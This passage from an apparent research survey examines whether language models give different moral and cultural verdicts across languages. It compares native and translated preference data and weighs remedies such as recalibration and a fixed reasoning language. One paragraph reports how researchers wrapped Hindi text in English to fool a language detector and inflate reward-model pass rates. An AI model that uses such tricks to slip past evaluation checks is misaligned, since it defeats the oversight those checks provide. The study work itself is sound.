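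Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, compared native and translated preferences more directly. Nine Chinese, Arab and Japanese annotators rated models' answers to questions about their cultures, such as how to behave as a guest. The researchers then trained four small models on these ratings or on translations of a general English dataset, UltraFeedback. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10:

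| Model | Arabic, translated data | Arabic, native data | Chinese, translated data | Chinese, native data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.77 | 5.85 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.85 | 5.06 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.88 | 3.87 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.22 | 2.39 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

Native data did better in seven of the eight comparisons, by an average of 0.1 points in Arabic and 0.4 in Chinese. But only the native data were about culture, so the topic could also explain the difference. A third dataset, HelpSteer3, helps separate the two explanations because fluent speakers judged its Chinese answers, but the requests were general. Training on it lowered three of the four models' scores on Chinese culture. The topic of the feedback therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether people give it in their own language.

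After training on the native ratings, all four models scored higher in all three languages on social norms, the category closest to morality. The average gain was about 0.4 points. The questions in this category are mostly about custom, so the gains don't show that native data would change a verdict on a sacrificial dilemma.

Even native annotators can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found that four answers sampled in the usual way included one expressing traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely within each country, so there may be no single Indian or Italian preference to learn.

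In UniMoral, people in six languages judged the same translated dilemmas, so a researcher could test whether preferences survive translation by checking, for example, how often the majority of English speakers and the majority of Hindi speakers chose the same action. But Kumar and Jurgens used only three judges per dilemma in each language. With so few judges, the two majorities would disagree on about 46 percent of dilemmas even if 60 percent of each population favored the same action. A reliable test will need many more judges per dilemma.

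### Should a model give one verdict in every language?

A developer who finds a difference between languages still has to decide whether to remove it. One argument for uniform verdicts is that translating a dilemma doesn't change its facts. Another is that users can't see the difference. The woman who asks in Hindi about her brother has no reason to suspect that the same model would have given her different advice in English.

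The main objection to a uniform verdict across languages is that some norms are local, and the verdict would often come from English. *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), for example, selects preference data in other languages partly by its consistency with English answers. This method can filter out bad answers, but it could also discard a Hindi answer that differs from the English one for a good reason.

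In the footbridge dilemma, the case for giving the same verdict in every language is strong. The man has the same claim not to be pushed whether the question is in Spanish or English. People in different countries differ in how readily they accept such sacrifices, but that doesn't justify a difference between languages. Even someone who believes that right and wrong depend on one's society should be troubled if a model tells a woman in Toronto that she may push the man when she asks in English but not when she asks in Chinese, since she lives in the same society either way.

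A model that always outputs "push" is perfectly consistent across languages, but that doesn't make its verdict right. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one method of improving a model judge raised its accuracy on a knowledge test from 56.2 to 58.5 percent while its consistency across languages fell. On a dilemma that divides thoughtful people, a developer could aim for the same explanation of the disagreement in every language instead of the same verdict.

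Etiquette is different because good advice depends on local custom, but that doesn't support one verdict per language either. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, collected norms for all 22 countries of the Arab League. According to their data, couples should avoid holding hands in public in Egypt and Syria, but doing so is acceptable in Lebanon and in Tunisian cities. A single answer for all Arabic speakers would be wrong for some of them. A good answer about Cairo should be the same in Arabic and English, and if the user doesn't name a place, the model should ask.

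Questions of family duty are harder. Suppose a man asks whether he must let his widowed father move in with him. The father may have planned his old age around the custom of living with a child, and there may be no care home nearby. Both circumstances matter, and both are more common in some countries than in others. But a custom can be unfair, for example if it always expects a daughter to give up her job, so knowing the custom doesn't settle whether to follow it. A model takes a side in that argument whether it always answers "no, it's your life" or always defers to custom.

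*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes separating criteria that hold in every language, such as factual accuracy, from those that need a local version, such as formality. Showing respect in Japanese and Korean, for example, requires particular verb forms. The local criteria would depend on the dialect, the social setting and the speakers' relationship as well as the language. This separation works well for the hand-holding question, but it leaves open whether a duty to take in one's father should hold in every language or have local versions.

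### Matching the remedy to the cause

Some differences between languages are clearly faults, and the right way to fix them depends on what causes them:

| Finding | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes with a more faithful translation | Translation | Better translation |
| Speakers judge the same case differently, and the training data miss this | Missing local judgments | Native data |
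| The model ranks cases alike but is harsher in one language | Different thresholds | Recalibrated severity |
| The verdict follows the language of the reasoning | Reasoning language | Fixed reasoning language |

Better machine translation is usually the cheapest of these, although having bilingual reviewers check moral terms such as "should" and "must" adds to the cost. It also has limits. *MPO* (2025) translated safety preferences with small, medium and large versions of the same translation system, and existing training methods gave unstable results across languages even with the largest version. Even a faithful translation doesn't show developers what Hindi speakers think about reporting a brother.

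Native data are expensive to collect. Community Alignment paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour. If a comparison takes three minutes, 10,000 comparisons in one language would cost $14,000 to $45,000 in wages, before recruitment and quality checks. Liang and colleagues saved money by having a model draft examples from English sources, including travel blogs and embassy advice. They employed 40 annotators to check the test data, who rejected about 15 percent of the English drafts. The much larger training set apparently was not checked this way, so it may contain a similar share of bad examples. The sources written for visitors may also exaggerate how strict local customs are.

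Recalibrating severity needs little computing. To correct the leniency that Li and colleagues found in Chinese, a developer could lower the threshold for a harsh verdict until the average matched the one in English. This would fix only the average, because reasoning in Chinese also made 808 verdicts harsher in their closer analysis of eight models. Lowering the threshold can't undo those 808, and for the averages to match, at least 808 others must still be more lenient in Chinese. A single adjustment for all eight models would therefore leave at least 1,616 verdicts that differ between the languages, or 12 percent of the pairs. Someone also has to decide that the English average is the right one.

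Another weakness of recalibrating a reward model is that the system must first identify the language. Zhou and colleagues set separate passing scores for English and Hindi so that half of the answers in each language would pass. They then wrapped Hindi content in English text. A language-detection tool labeled 44 percent of these mixed prompts as English, and the share of answers that passed rose to 75 percent.

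Having a model always reason in English sacrifices almost no accuracy, since models generally reason best in English, as *Think Natively* (2025) notes. But a user who doesn't read English can't check the reasoning, and it may omit considerations that are easier to express in her language. Reasoning in the user's language avoids these problems, but it can make answers less accurate, and it brings back the variation that a fixed reasoning language is meant to remove. *Think Natively* tries to reduce the loss of accuracy by penalizing a model for leaving the user's language and using the model's English reasoning as a guide. Even a fixed reasoning language would not make verdicts uniform, since changing the language of the question can flip them too.
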